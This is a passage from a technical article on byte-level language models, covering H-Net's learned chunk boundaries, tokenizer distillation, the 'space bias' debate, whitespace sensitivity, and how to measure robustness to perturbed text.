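For N = 6, this loss is 1 when F and G are both 1/6, 1.8 when both are 1/2, and 6 when every byte starts a chunk with certainty. Training can adjust only G directly, because F counts yes-or-no decisions. The slope of the loss with respect to G is N(NF − 1)/(N − 1), which is positive when more than one byte in N starts a chunk, so training then pushes the probabilities down.

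The full training loss is the next-byte loss plus 0.03 times L_ratio. The extra term influences how many boundaries there are but not where they go, and even the number is only approximate. With a target of 6, the smaller one-stage H-Net ended up with 4.8 bytes per chunk. (In a two-stage H-Net, the main network is itself an H-Net, which groups the chunks into larger chunks.)

### Copying a tokenizer

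H-Net learns its boundaries from next-byte prediction, without examples of correct ones. Bao and colleagues used the same architecture but gave it examples. They wanted to convert existing models, mainly Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 4B, into byte-level models without training from scratch. This is a form of distillation, in which a student model learns to reproduce a teacher's outputs. The student's main network starts with the teacher's weights, which were trained on tokens, so the student needs chunks that resemble tokens.

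The first stage of the recipe has three steps, each using about 10 billion bytes of text:

1. Train the encoder so that its vector at the last byte of each token matches the teacher's stored vector for that token.
2. Train the encoder and the main network to reproduce the teacher's probabilities for the next token, using the boundaries from the teacher's tokenizer.
3. Freeze the main network and train the boundary predictor to reproduce those boundaries itself.

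In a test on a smaller model, OLMo 2 1B, training for all three goals at once lowered HellaSwag accuracy from 65.4% to 43.8%. A second training stage, on another 95 billion bytes, replaces the student's token output with byte output.

For the third step, each byte i has a label y_i, which is 1 if the byte is the last one in a token and 0 otherwise. The loss is the cross-entropy between these labels and the predicted probabilities, averaged over the L bytes of the text:

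L_boundary = −(1/L) × Σ [y_i ln p_i + (1 − y_i) ln(1 − p_i)].

A predicted boundary probability of 0.80 adds 0.22 to the loss at the end of a token and 1.61 in the middle of one. The predictor therefore minimizes its loss by matching the tokenizer's boundaries, whether or not they are good.

Bao and colleagues also changed the predictor to compare each byte with the next one and mark where chunks end. The original H-Net compares each byte with the one before it and marks where chunks start.

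*Bolmo* (Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues, 2025), another project that converts token-based models, explains why this extra byte matters. A tokenizer would typically end a token after "Wor" in "Hello Wor!" but not in "Hello World!". A predictor that has read only as far as the "r" has the same input in both cases, so it must get one of them wrong. Reading the next byte, "!" or "l", lets it tell the two cases apart.

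A predictor without lookahead could mark the starts of tokens instead, but then it detects each boundary one byte late. In "flowerbed", it would pass the main network a vector for "flowerb" instead of "flower". Minixhofer and colleagues found that predictors without lookahead could match the tokenizer's boundaries or the teacher's vectors, but not both. With one byte of lookahead, their predictor could match both, and it quickly agreed with the tokenizer on more than 99% of bytes.

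Lookahead works only on text that already exists. When the model writes, it chooses among 512 symbols, two for each possible byte, and one symbol in each pair also marks the end of a chunk.

One byte of lookahead is not always enough to tell whether a token has ended. Hwang and colleagues, who had tried a similar conversion, point out that Llama 3's tokenizer splits "distill" into "dist" and "ill" but keeps "distinct" whole. After "dist", the next byte is "i" in both words. But in normally spaced text, the byte before a space is the end of a token, so the predictor can detect that boundary with only one byte of lookahead. In Hermann and colleagues' terms, the space is both highly predictive and highly available.

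### The discovery of space bias

Bao and colleagues plotted where their trained predictor placed boundaries in an example sentence. The chunks consistently ended at the byte just before a space. They called this pattern space bias, described the predictor as "heavily overfitted to a specific surface pattern", and then tested a penalty to discourage the bias.

They also use it to explain two of the HellaSwag perturbations. AntSpeak adds so many spaces that the predictor ends a chunk at every character, and Drop removes spaces that the predictor needs to find sensible chunks. For example, a rule that always cuts just before a space divides "She washed the dogs." into four chunks. It divides the AntSpeak version into at least 17, most of them a single letter with a space, and the Drop version, "She wased thedogs.", into three, the last of which is "thedogs.". The main network learned from chunks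 that match ordinary tokens, so both versions give it unfamiliar input.

This account is plausible, but "overfitted" is questionable. A model overfits when it learns patterns in its training data that don't hold elsewhere, and this pattern holds in all normally spaced English. Bao and colleagues also trained the predictor to produce it. The tokenizer starts a new token at each space, so the byte before a space has the label 1, and a predictor that missed those boundaries would have a higher loss. Even on "S H E", where the chunks are useless as words, a tokenizer of this kind separates the letters, so a predictor that copied it perfectly would separate them too.

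The example sentence is also weak evidence because common English words are usually single tokens, so nearly all the tokenizer's boundaries in a sentence made of them fall at spaces. A predictor that had learned all the tokenizer's splitting rules would split such a sentence almost the same way as one that only detected spaces.

Hwang and colleagues provide a better test. They trained an H-Net to copy the boundaries of Llama 3.2 3B's tokenizer, and checked whether it had only learned to split at spaces. That rule would be right for fewer than 95% of bytes, while their model was right for more than 99.5%. Every space starts a token, so the rule's only errors are the boundaries it misses, which make up more than 5% of bytes. The model was wrong on fewer than 0.5% of bytes, so it must have found at least nine in ten of these boundaries. At roughly 4.7 bytes per token, they are about a quarter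 of all boundaries.

Their predictor worked without lookahead, so the figures don't apply exactly to the one that Bao and colleagues trained. But an experiment by Bao and colleagues supports the same conclusion. When they replaced the built-in predictor with a separate four-layer network that had to find the boundaries alone, accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, fell from 69.5% to 39.1%. Such a network should find spaces easily, so the drop probably came from errors at other boundaries, which the built-in predictor handled better.

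Converted models also copy their tokenizers closely in other languages. Kim (2026), in *The Right Byte First*, examined a version of Qwen3 8B converted by the Bolmo method. The study covered 18 languages, chosen mostly because the tokenizer often splits their characters. In each one, the converted model kept at least 97% of the original tokenizer's boundaries, including many inside a character. Splitting at spaces is therefore one of several patterns that these boundary predictors learn from their labels.

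The accuracy figures also provide no evidence that space bias was the main reason the student did worse than its teacher. If it were, the student should have fallen furthest behind under AntSpeak and Drop, but the Llama student was slightly ahead on both (48.8% against 46.6% on AntSpeak and 52.3% against 52.0% on Drop). Its largest deficit was under Uppercase (64.8% against 69.1%), which leaves every space in place. This comparison cannot rule out harm from space bias, because the teacher's tokenizer also splits at spaces and the two models may share the weakness.

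### Finding spaces without labels

Labels cannot be the whole explanation, because some models learn to split at spaces without them. Hwang and colleagues trained the one-stage H-Net with only the next-byte loss and the ratio loss, and found that it placed most of its boundaries at whitespace, much as Slagle's rule does. In the two-stage version, the first stage also placed boundaries at the first few letters of each word.

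Models probably split text at spaces because the start of a word is hard to predict. The next letter after "She washe" is almost certainly "d", but almost any letter could follow "She washed the ". When a chunk starts at the space, the main network runs at that position, and its output helps predict the first letter of the next word.

Neitemeier, Serra and colleagues (2026), in *SOMBRERO*, measured this idea using surprisal. The surprisal of a byte is −log₂ P, where P is the probability the model gave it, so a byte with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits. Their score, boundary enrichment, is the average surprisal of the next byte at chunk starts divided by the average at all positions. Learned boundaries scored significantly higher than the same pattern of boundaries shifted along the text.

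They also added a loss, (1 − P − p)², that raises the boundary probability p where the model gives the next byte a low probability P. In models with about a billion parameters, the new design, which included this loss and other changes, gave a better balance of accuracy and computation on English, German, code and mathematical text. This supports the view that boundaries work well at hard-to-predict positions, and in English many of those come right after a space.

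H-Net's predictor starts chunks where neighbouring vectors differ, so another possible explanation for its behaviour is that a space simply looks different from a letter. *You Can Learn Tokenization End-to-End with Reinforcement Learning* (Dauncey and Wattenhofer, 2026) removes this built-in preference. Its model gives each byte a boundary probability and samples boundaries from these probabilities. Training scores each choice by how well the model predicts the later bytes, with nearby bytes weighted more heavily than distant ones, compared with a prediction from its early layers, which run before any boundaries are drawn. If the score is above the average for the same position in other texts, training makes that choice more likely.

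With a target of five bytes per chunk, a model of 147 million parameters learned to place boundaries at spaces and line breaks. It needed 1.297 bits per byte to encode new text (fewer bits mean better prediction), about the same as a model with boundaries from a tokenizer (1.299). An H-Net of the same size needed 1.386, slightly more than a model with evenly spaced boundaries (1.376), so H-Net's method does not find good boundaries at every scale.

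The compression target also affects where the models split text. Dauncey and Wattenhofer trained smaller models with targets of 2, 4 and 6 bytes per chunk. At 4 and 6, the boundaries again followed the spaces, and the models split some of the longer words. At 2, the model cut the text almost exactly every two bytes, with extra boundaries at full stops.

English has too few spaces for a boundary every two bytes, so splitting at spaces alone could not have met that target. H-Net's target of 6 matches the average chunk length that Slagle's rule produces on English, so Hwang and colleagues had allowed H-Net about as many boundaries as there are space-like bytes. The smaller models also differed in depth, because Dauncey and Wattenhofer kept the total computation constant, so the target may not be the only cause of the change. The two-byte model had the lowest loss of the three, so spaces are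 not always the best places to split, even in English.

On Python code, the same method learned to start chunks at the beginning of module names and to group spaces together. It placed few boundaries in the Apache License, a legal notice that appears in many files. The notice is full of spaces, but a model that has seen it hundreds of times can predict it easily. This suggests that the model placed boundaries where the text was hard to predict, rather than wherever there was a space.

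### Where spaces are missing or less useful

When Hwang and colleagues removed some of the spaces from a passage, the one-stage H-Net often still placed a boundary between the words. The encoder's vectors reflect the preceding bytes, so the predictor can detect the end of a likely word without a space. This is one example and not a measured rate, but it shows that a predictor can favour spaces in clean text without depending on them entirely. Bao and colleagues' explanation of Drop assumes a stronger dependence, which their predictor may well have, since it learned from a tokenizer's labels instead of from the difficulty of the next byte.

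Results on other kinds of text show how much a model gains from learning its boundaries. Hwang and colleagues trained models that use similar amounts of compute on English, computer code and Chinese. The table gives the bits per byte that each model needed.

| Text | Tokenizer | Cuts at space-like bytes | Two-stage H-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.730 | 0.726 | 0.715 |
| Code | 0.3376 | 0.3163 | 0.3161 |
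| Chinese | 0.7404 | 0.7478 | 0.7032 |

Compared with the fixed rule, learned boundaries reduced the bits needed to encode the text by 6.0% on Chinese, but by only 1.5% on English and less than 0.1% on code. On a Chinese test of working out what a pronoun refers to, the two-stage H-Net scored 66.3%, the model using the fixed rule 62.9% and the tokenized model 59.9%. The fixed rule has few cues to use in Chinese, where its chunks averaged 3.38 bytes, barely more than one character.

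Part of H-Net's advantage comes from its second stage, which the fixed-rule model lacks. Hwang and colleagues also tested a one-stage H-Net of this size on English, and it needed 0.728 bits per byte, slightly more than the fixed-rule model. Learning the boundaries brought no clear benefit in that test, which suggests that spaces were already close to the best choice for a single level of chunks.

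Text encoding also favors spaces in predictors with one byte of lookahead. A space is a single byte, so that lookahead identifies it fully. A Chinese character or a Korean syllable usually takes three bytes, and the first contains only 4 of the 16 bits that identify it. Kim trained small predictors to copy a tokenizer's boundaries from text in a different encoding that puts 8 of those bits first. With the same lookahead of one unit, errors fell by 35% in Chinese and 73% in Korean.

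## How much do language models with ordinary tokenizers depend on spacing and formatting?

Most language models have no boundary predictor, so the fixed rules of a tokenizer determine how spaces reach them.

Many tokenizers first split text at whitespace and at changes between letters, digits and punctuation, keeping a single space with the word after it. Their vocabularies therefore often contain the same word twice, once with a space in front and once without. The model looks up a separate vector for each version. Nothing in the lookup links these vectors, so the model has to learn from its training text that "dogs" means the same thing with or without the space.

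Here is how such a tokenizer might divide three versions of a sentence. Dots stand for spaces and bars for token boundaries.

```
She washed the dogs      She | ·washed | ·the | ·dogs
She washed the  dogs     She | ·washed | ·the | · | ·dogs
She washed thedogs       She | ·washed | ·the | dogs
```

A doubled space adds a token. A missing space leaves the number of tokens unchanged here, but replaces "·dogs" with its duplicate, "dogs". A misplaced space can do more damage by breaking up the words on both sides of it. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2026) gives a Turkish example. Llama 3.2's tokenizer divides "gün sayısı" ("number of days") into its two words, but if the space moves one letter to the right, giving "güns ayısı", the tokens are "gü", "ns", "ay" and "ısı".

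### A space at the end of the prompt

Duplicate tokens cause particular trouble where a prompt ends and the model's own text begins. If the prompt is "She washed the", the natural next token is "·dogs". If the prompt ends with a space, that space becomes a separate token, and the model has to continue with "dogs" without a space. This sequence is rare in training data because the tokenizer normally joins the space to the word. In the example above, a lone space comes before "·dogs", so a model that had learned this pattern would write a second space.

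In *Proxy Compression for Language Modeling*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems. Each prompt gives the start of a function with a description of what it should do, and the model writes the rest. They removed any whitespace from the end of each prompt, then added one of eight endings made of spaces, tabs and line breaks.

They compared three models with 7 billion parameters and a similar training budget. One used an ordinary tokenizer and one used only raw bytes. The third used their own method, proxy compression, in which 90% of the training samples are compressed (here, into tokens) and 10% are raw bytes. After training, this model works on raw bytes alone. The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved on the first attempt.

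| Ending added to the prompt | Tokenizer | Bytes only | Proxy-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.15 | 27.44 | 31.71 |
| Line break | 3.05 | 26.83 | 34.15 |
| Space, line break | 0.61 | 26.83 | 32.32 |
| Two line breaks | 0.00 | 28.05 | 31.10 |
| Line break, three spaces | 33.54 | 27.44 | 32.32 |
| Line break, four spaces | 25.61 | 27.44 | 32.32 |
| Mean of all nine versions | 20.60 | 27.24 | 32.39 |
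| Standard deviation | 14.05 | 0.70 | 0.88 |

The tokenizer-based model solved 56 problems on unmodified prompts, four more than the proxy-trained model. Adding a single line break to the end of the prompt reduced the tokenizer-based model's total to five.

The results with three and four spaces suggest why. Python programmers usually indent the body of a function by four spaces. Many tokenizers would put the line break and the first three spaces into one token and join the fourth space to the next word, as in "·return". A prompt therefore ends at a normal token boundary after three spaces but not after four. With such a tokenizer, a line break would be its own token mainly before a line with no indentation. A model that had learned this would respond to a bare line break by ending the function before writing its body. This is only an inference from the scores, but it would explain why a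 line break alone did much more harm than a line break followed by some spaces.

Zheng and colleagues also ran a broader test, which counted a problem as solved only if the model solved all five altered versions. Averaged over four kinds of change, the tokenizer-based model's score fell from 32.9% to 14.9%, the byte model's from 26.2% to 18.7% and the proxy-trained model's from 32.9% to 19.1%. The tokenizer-based model differed most from the others on changes to formatting, such as whitespace and indentation.

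### Replacing a word with itself

Duplicate tokens may also cause errors in the middle of a text. In *Say Anything but This*, Ayoobi, Armstrong and Mukherjee (2026) put brackets around 5% of the words in news articles, excluding very common words such as "the". They told open models from four families to replace only the bracketed words. In more than 11,000 attempts, a noticeable share of the outputs contained the original word, built from different tokens.

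Ayoobi and colleagues call this a phantom edit. In one case, the input had "unbelievable" as a single token, and the model wrote it as three: "un", "bel" and "ievable". The tokens changed, but a reader would see no difference. They describe eight types, three of which involve spaces or line breaks. In Gemma 3 4B, which they examined more closely, about 72% of the phantom edits swapped one single token for another. They attribute these mostly to pairs of tokens that differ only by a leading space. Larger models did not reliably do better.

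They argue that the models mistake a change of tokens for a change of words. The experiment does not establish this, partly because a word right after an opening bracket has no space before it. If a model drops the brackets and copies the word, it will normally use the token that begins with a space. A failure to follow the instruction could therefore look like a phantom edit.

When Ayoobi and colleagues prevented the models from using the tokens that appeared in phantom edits, the rate of these edits fell to between 0% and about 5%. Most models also left fewer words unchanged. This shows that the models could often find a suitable replacement. But blocking a word's usual token forces a model to write something else, whatever the reason for the original error, so the result doesn't show that duplicate tokens caused the phantom edits.

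### Fourteen models that differ in their tokenizers

Released models differ in so many ways that it is hard to isolate the effect of their tokenizers by comparing them. Altıntaş and colleagues therefore trained 14 models of about a billion parameters that had different tokenizers but the same design, starting parameters and mix of training text. They trained each model on about 100 billion tokens, so models whose tokenizers fit more text into each token got more text.

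The test consists mainly of easy multiple-choice questions, such as "The capital of France is", in five languages. Native speakers wrote altered versions of each question. The test measures the share of its clean accuracy that a model loses on the altered versions, so a fall from 90% to 72% counts as a loss of 20%.

The tokenizers handle whitespace in four ways, apart from ByT5's, which uses bytes. The table gives each group's range of losses in English when the questions had missing spaces and when they had spaces between letters.

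| Treatment of whitespace | Tokenizers | Missing spaces | Spaced letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduces any run of whitespace to one space | mBERT, XGLM | 13–24% | 59–61% |
| Has predefined tokens for runs of several lengths | Phi-3, Gemma 2 | 15–18% | 64–68% |
| Gives each whitespace character its own token | GPT-2 | 16% | 63% |
| Learns tokens for runs from data | Eight others | 12–21% | 53–72% |
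| Uses raw bytes | ByT5 | 18% | 69% |

The ranges overlap so much that the treatment of whitespace explains little of the difference between models. The comparison is also rough, because the tokenizers differ in other respects and the English part of the test has 1,180 examples spread over 42 kinds of change. With about 28 examples of each kind, one answer can move a model's accuracy on that kind by more than three points.

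On average, the models lost about a sixth of their accuracy when spaces were missing and 64% of it when letters were spaced out. A model that starts at 95% would then fall to 34%, not far above the 25% it would get by guessing. ByT5 did no better than the others on spaced letters, although its vocabulary has no rare word pieces. Unusual tokens therefore cannot be the only reason models fail on such text.

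TokenMonster, an unusual tokenizer that avoids separate tokens for a word with and without a leading space, gave the most robust model. Its accuracy fell 17% on average across all the perturbations, compared with 24% for the whole group. Altıntaş and colleagues suspect that representing words consistently helps. But the model also had the lowest clean accuracy, 76% against an average of 84%, and its accuracy fell 66% when letters were spaced out, about as much as the other models' did.

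The change of script, rather than the missing spaces, probably caused the models' 53% loss on Chinese questions without spaces. Those questions were in pinyin, which writes Chinese in Latin letters, and the models lost even more, 60%, on pinyin with spaces.

The other result comes from a question about cubic metres, which all 14 models correctly answered with "volume" when the unit was written as a plain "m^3". Eight answered correctly when the unit had the dollar signs that mark a formula in the typesetting language LaTeX, and two when it also had braces. Adding spaces inside the braces left the number at two. The drop therefore came from the dollar signs and braces, although Altıntaş and colleagues cite this example to show that trivial differences in whitespace can be catastrophic.

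### Do larger and newer models have the same problem?

Altıntaş and colleagues tested the effect of model size by training models with the Llama 3.2 tokenizer at three sizes. The average loss was 26% with 300 million parameters, 26% with 1 billion and 22% with 7 billion. They conclude that the choice of tokenizer matters more for robustness than model size or the amount of training.

By contrast, their models' loss on noisy English text, which includes typing errors and missing spaces, fell from 20% to 15% to 9% as the models grew. Released models, which had far more training, lost 6% on average. Meta's Llama 3.2 1B lost 8%, about half as much as the model of the same size and with the same tokenizer that Altıntaş and colleagues trained. The two models' training data differ, but the comparison suggests that more training can reduce the problem without a new tokenizer.

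In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested models, including the commercial models GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on eight common benchmarks after altering the questions in ways meant to preserve the right answer. The altered questions kept all the crucial information in 99.8% of the cases they checked. Average performance fell by up to about 21%. A single perturbation changed the ranking of the models in 63% of cases, and perturbations accounted for up to half of the variance in a model's performance.

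Other papers quote a maximum loss of 12%. One of them, *perturber* (Tran, 2026), takes that figure from an earlier version of *Brittlebench*, and the October 2026 version has the higher figure. Tran also describes the 63% as reversals between two models. Romanou and colleagues' own summary refers more loosely to changes in relative ranking, which a small change in accuracy can cause when models have similar scores.

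The figure for variance is easy to misread as well. Let Y be 1 if a model answers a question correctly in one particular version and 0 if it doesn't. The variance of Y over all questions and versions has two parts:

Var(Y) = V_item + V_prompt.

V_item is the variance between the questions' average scores, which is high when some questions are always easy and others always hard. V_prompt is the average variance in score between versions of the same question. Romanou and colleagues define brittleness as V_prompt divided by the total variance.

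Suppose a model always gets 90 of 100 questions right and gets each of the other ten right in half of the versions. Its average accuracy is 95%, and the total variance is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. The ten unstable questions contribute 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.025 to V_prompt, so perturbations account for 53% of the variance (the brittleness), even though 90% of the answers never change. Romanou and colleagues also ran each test only once, so random variation in the models' answers may have added to V_prompt.

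Their accuracy figures better show the size of the effect. The table shows how many points six of the eight models lost under the most harmful change of each type, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks. Word-level changes include typing errors, extra spaces, and split or merged words. Padding consists of spaces, quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt.

| Model | Word-level changes | Padding |
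|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.5 | 16.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 |

Padding had little effect on the two commercial models but lowered the scores of the smallest models in the table by 16 to 22 points. Word-level changes hurt the commercial models about as much as they hurt the others. The table doesn't show how much of that harm came from spacing, since the worst word-level change may have been a typing error. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, which may have made it less robust than it is in normal use.

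Broader studies of prompt wording also suggest that sensitivity has declined. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a 45-point difference between the best and worst prompts for Llama 2 70B, a model from 2023. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) found that sensitivity fell with model size within a series, and that almost all instruction-tuned models were less sensitive than their base models.

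*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested language models on the US law school admission test. The strongest models scored 97–99% whether they received no special prompt, an expert persona or a required answer format. On 1,037 questions, the scores of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 under these conditions were statistically equivalent to within two points. The study did not vary spacing, and GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 date from 2025, so the results do not show how much spacing alone affects the strongest models of late 2026.

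### Learned shortcuts and unfamiliar tokens

Odd spacing can lower a model's accuracy because the model has learned a shortcut, using spacing as evidence for its answer, or because the spacing produces a token sequence that was rare in the training data. A shortcut should lead to the particular error that the cue predicts, while a rare sequence gives no reason to expect one kind of error over another.

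HumanEval may provide an example of each. If the explanation above is right, a bare line break works as a shortcut because it is a common token that reliably came before unindented lines in training. When it appears inside a function, the model still writes an unindented line next and fails almost every time. The ending with four spaces is closer to an unfamiliar sequence, because the model has to continue with a token that rarely follows indentation. It still solves 42 problems with that ending, compared with 56 without an added ending.

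In *Broken Words, Broken Performance*, Pawar, Apte and colleagues (2025) looked for the effect of unfamiliar tokens in ordinary text. They scored each input by how badly the tokenizer had broken up its words, then checked whether models made more errors on inputs with worse scores. With their best measure, the link was statistically significant in 17 of 28 combinations of model and data set.

Part of this correlation may arise because tokenizers tend to split rare words, and questions with rare words may be harder however they are tokenized. The best measure used the model's own probabilities for the pieces of each split word, so it partly reflects how surprising the word was. Pawar and colleagues describe poor tokenization as only a weak cause of errors.

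Ayoobi and colleagues propose, as future work, a more direct test that would keep the text the same and change only the tokens. A tokenizer normally gives "unbelievable" one token, but an experimenter can feed it to the model as three pieces. Any loss of accuracy must then come from the tokens, because the letters and spaces have not changed. To detect a shortcut, the experimenter would instead use familiar tokens and make the cue point to the wrong answer, as Singh did with capitals and film reviews.

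The two problems need different remedies. For unfamiliar tokens, developers can use raw bytes or train the model on varied tokenizations of the same text. They can also try to repair the tokens when the model is in use. Token healing, for example, handles a stray space at the end of a prompt by removing the last token and having the model generate that part again.

Altıntaş and colleagues tried a more general repair, which converts a tokenizer-based model's predictions into byte predictions without retraining the model. In their model with the Gemma 2 tokenizer, it reduced the average share of accuracy lost under perturbation from 26% to 17%, but it also reduced clean accuracy from 86% to 65%. Multiplying clean accuracy by the average share kept gives a rough perturbed accuracy of 64% before conversion and 54% after, so the model probably got worse on altered text too.

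None of these methods would stop a classifier from treating capitals as a sign of a negative review, because the capitals are in the text however it is divided. Removing that shortcut would require training data with enough positive reviews in capitals and negative ones in lower case that capitals no longer predict a negative review.

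## How should robustness be measured, and how can the numbers mislead?

Testing a model on both clean and perturbed text gives two accuracies. Researchers combine them in several ways, and two reasonable formulas can rank the same two models differently for robustness. Some formulas give a perfect score to a program that ignores its input.

### Five measures

Let C be clean accuracy and P perturbed accuracy, both in percent. P measures how often the model is right on altered text, but not how much the alteration lowered its accuracy, since a model with a low C will have a low P even if the alteration does no harm.

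The gap gives the harm in percentage points:

Δ = C − P.

The robustness score, which Hwang and colleagues define for HellaSwag, gives the percentage of above-chance accuracy that survives:

score = 100 × (P − 25) / (C − 25).

Guessing among four endings is right 25% of the time, so the formula subtracts 25 points from both accuracies. A model that falls from 85% to 55% has a gap of 30 points. Its score is 50, because it keeps 30 of its 60 points above chance.

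Rearranging gives Δ = (C − 25) × (1 − score/100), so if two models have the same score below 100, the one with higher clean accuracy has the larger gap. At a score of 50, the gap is 30 points for a model that starts at 85% and 5 points for one that starts at 35%. This complicates a finding in *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026), which tested models on reworded questions from MMLU, a four-choice exam covering many subjects. Larger models lost more accuracy (the correlation with size was 0.84), which the paper presents as a sign that they are less robust on this exam. But larger models usually start higher, so they could lose more points even if every model lost the same share of its above-chance accuracy.

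The share of unchanged answers ignores the labels altogether. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, call it label stability. For one input with K altered versions, it is

S = (1/K) × (number of versions on which the model keeps its original answer),

and averaging S over all inputs gives a figure for the model.

*Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter measure, which counts a question as consistent only if the model gives the same answer under all 24 test conditions, such as paraphrases, random added strings and tabs in place of spaces. If a model were right 96% of the time and made its errors at random, it would be right under all 24 conditions on only 0.96^24 = 38% of questions. Models with 95–97% accuracy on film reviews were consistent on 81–94%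 of them, so they must have made most of their errors on the same reviews each time.

Worst-group accuracy requires labels for the cue as well as the answer. The experimenter sorts the test examples into groups by both, such as positive reviews in capitals and positive reviews in lower case, and reports the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. If letter case agrees with sentiment in 95% of reviews, a classifier that uses only case is right 95% of the time overall but has a worst-group accuracy of 0%. The measure can reveal reliance only on cues that somebody has labeled, and it is noisy when the exceptions are rare. Among 1,000 such reviews, about 50 would have misleading case. If these were split evenly between two groups of 25, a single answer would change a group's accuracy by four percentage points.

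### A perfect score for a useless program

By Chizhov and colleagues' count, the third ending is correct in 2,552 of the 10,042 items in HellaSwag's validation set, which researchers normally use for testing. A program that always picks the third ending is therefore right 25.4% of the time, no matter how the text changes. Its gap is zero, its answers all stay the same, and its robustness score under Hwang and colleagues' formula is 100. A program that always picks the first ending is right 24.9% of the time and has no score, because the formula then divides by zero.

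Both programs do poorly on perturbed accuracy, where they score no better than guessing. They also do poorly on worst-group accuracy if the groups depend on which ending is right, because each program scores 0% on three of the four groups.

Trained models can also be consistently wrong. Kalita and Singh altered images slightly, for example by rotating or blurring them, and found that models trained on retinal scans kept many of their wrong answers. The models' average consistency was far higher than their accuracy. Some diagnoses were more common in the training data than in the test data, and correcting for this removed about 40% of the difference.

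Ashury-Tahan and colleagues argue that consistency mostly follows accuracy, so researchers may not need to put so much effort into measuring it separately. Across nine models and six data sets, accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in consistency. But the data sets ranged from film reviews to graduate-level science, so much of that figure probably reflects the difference between easy and hard tasks, and it is weaker evidence about how two models compare on the same task. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, two OpenAI models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, differed in accuracy by only one point, but the larger model was consistent on 78% of questions and the smaller on 56%.

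### H-Net's robustness table

Hwang and colleagues ran the five HellaSwag perturbations on ten models at their smaller size, all trained on the same clean text. The table shows six of the models, with P averaged over the five perturbations. LlamaByte is the plain transformer that runs all its layers on every byte, and SpaceByte++ is Hwang and colleagues' improved version of SpaceByte.

| Model | Clean (C) | Perturbed (P) | Gap (Δ) | Score |
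|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaByte | 40.5 | 30.7 | 9.8 | 36.9 |
| SpaceByte | 49.0 | 34.3 | 14.7 | 38.1 |
| Transformer with tokenizer | 54.5 | 30.9 | 23.6 | 20.2 |
| H-Net, cut every six bytes | 54.7 | 36.1 | 18.6 | 37.3 |
| SpaceByte++ | 55.7 | 36.2 | 19.5 | 36.4 |
| Two-stage H-Net | 57.4 | 38.0 | 19.4 | 39.0 |

The two-stage H-Net has the highest perturbed accuracy and the highest score. (Its score should be about 40, going by the accuracies in the same row.) LlamaByte has by far the smallest gap and the lowest perturbed accuracy.

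LlamaByte and the tokenizer-based Transformer are almost equally accurate on perturbed text, at 30.7% and 30.9%. Yet their robustness scores are far apart:

```
Transformer:  100 × (30.9 − 25) / (54.5 − 25)  =  100 × 5.9 / 29.5  =  20
LlamaByte:    100 × (30.7 − 25) / (40.5 − 25)  =  100 × 5.7 / 15.5  =  37
```

LlamaByte and the Transformer have nearly the same accuracy on altered text, which is the numerator of the ratio. LlamaByte scores higher because its accuracy on clean text, the denominator, is 14 points lower. Someone choosing between the two would therefore do better with the Transformer on clean text and about equally well with either on altered text.

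The Transformer's low score probably isn't only an artefact. The H-Net that cuts its input after every sixth byte has almost the same clean accuracy, 54.7%, but its perturbed accuracy is five points higher. When two models have equal clean accuracy above chance, the gap and the score depend only on perturbed accuracy, so all three measures must rank the models the same way. This comparison is therefore much better evidence than the difference between scores of 37 and 20 that the tokenizer-based model is less robust.

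The score can also fall when a model improves on both clean and perturbed text. SpaceByte++ is 6.7 points more accurate than SpaceByte on clean text and 1.9 points more accurate on perturbed text, but its score is lower, at 36.4 against 38.1. To keep a score of 38.1, a model has to gain 0.381 points on perturbed text for every point it gains on clean text, so SpaceByte++ would have needed to gain 2.6 points on perturbed text. The gap is an even stricter measure, because it grows unless perturbed accuracy rises at least as much as clean accuracy.

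The same problem affects measures that divide by clean accuracy without subtracting chance. Of the 14 models that Altıntaş and colleagues trained, the one with the TokenMonster tokenizer lost the smallest share of its accuracy on altered text, but it also had the lowest clean accuracy. Multiplying clean accuracy by the share kept gives an accuracy on altered text of roughly 63% for that model and 64% for the group average, so it was no more accurate than average on altered text.

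*How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) compared the effects of perturbations on models' outputs, internal representations and attention heads, and found that the ranking of perturbations by damage depended on the metric.

### What the average hides

The average over five perturbations also hides where H-Net's advantage lies. The table below gives the accuracy on each perturbation for five of the ten models. The fourth row is an H-Net that splits its input at spaces and similar characters.

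| Model | AntSpeak | Drop | Repeat | Random Case | Uppercase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaByte | 30.4 | 28.1 | 27.2 | 29.3 | 38.5 |
| Transformer with tokenizer | 31.1 | 29.9 | 27.8 | 27.1 | 38.9 |
| H-Net, cut every six bytes | 30.5 | 31.2 | 29.6 | 35.4 | 53.4 |
| H-Net, cut at spaces | 30.8 | 31.2 | 29.4 | 38.6 | 54.0 |
| Two-stage H-Net | 30.8 | 32.1 | 30.4 | 39.3 | 57.1 |

The two-stage H-Net beats the Transformer by 18.2 points under Uppercase and 12.2 under Random Case, but by only two to three points under Drop and Repeat, and it is slightly behind under AntSpeak. The two case perturbations account for 87% of its lead in the average score. The table is therefore good evidence that H-Net handles unusual capitalization better, but weak evidence about spacing.

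It also gives little support to the idea that cutting at spaces makes a model fragile. An H-Net that cuts after every sixth byte cannot have a space bias, but it did no better than the H-Net that cuts at spaces under AntSpeak or Drop, and only 0.2 points better under Repeat. However, all these accuracies are so low that a real difference might not show.

### How much of a difference is luck?

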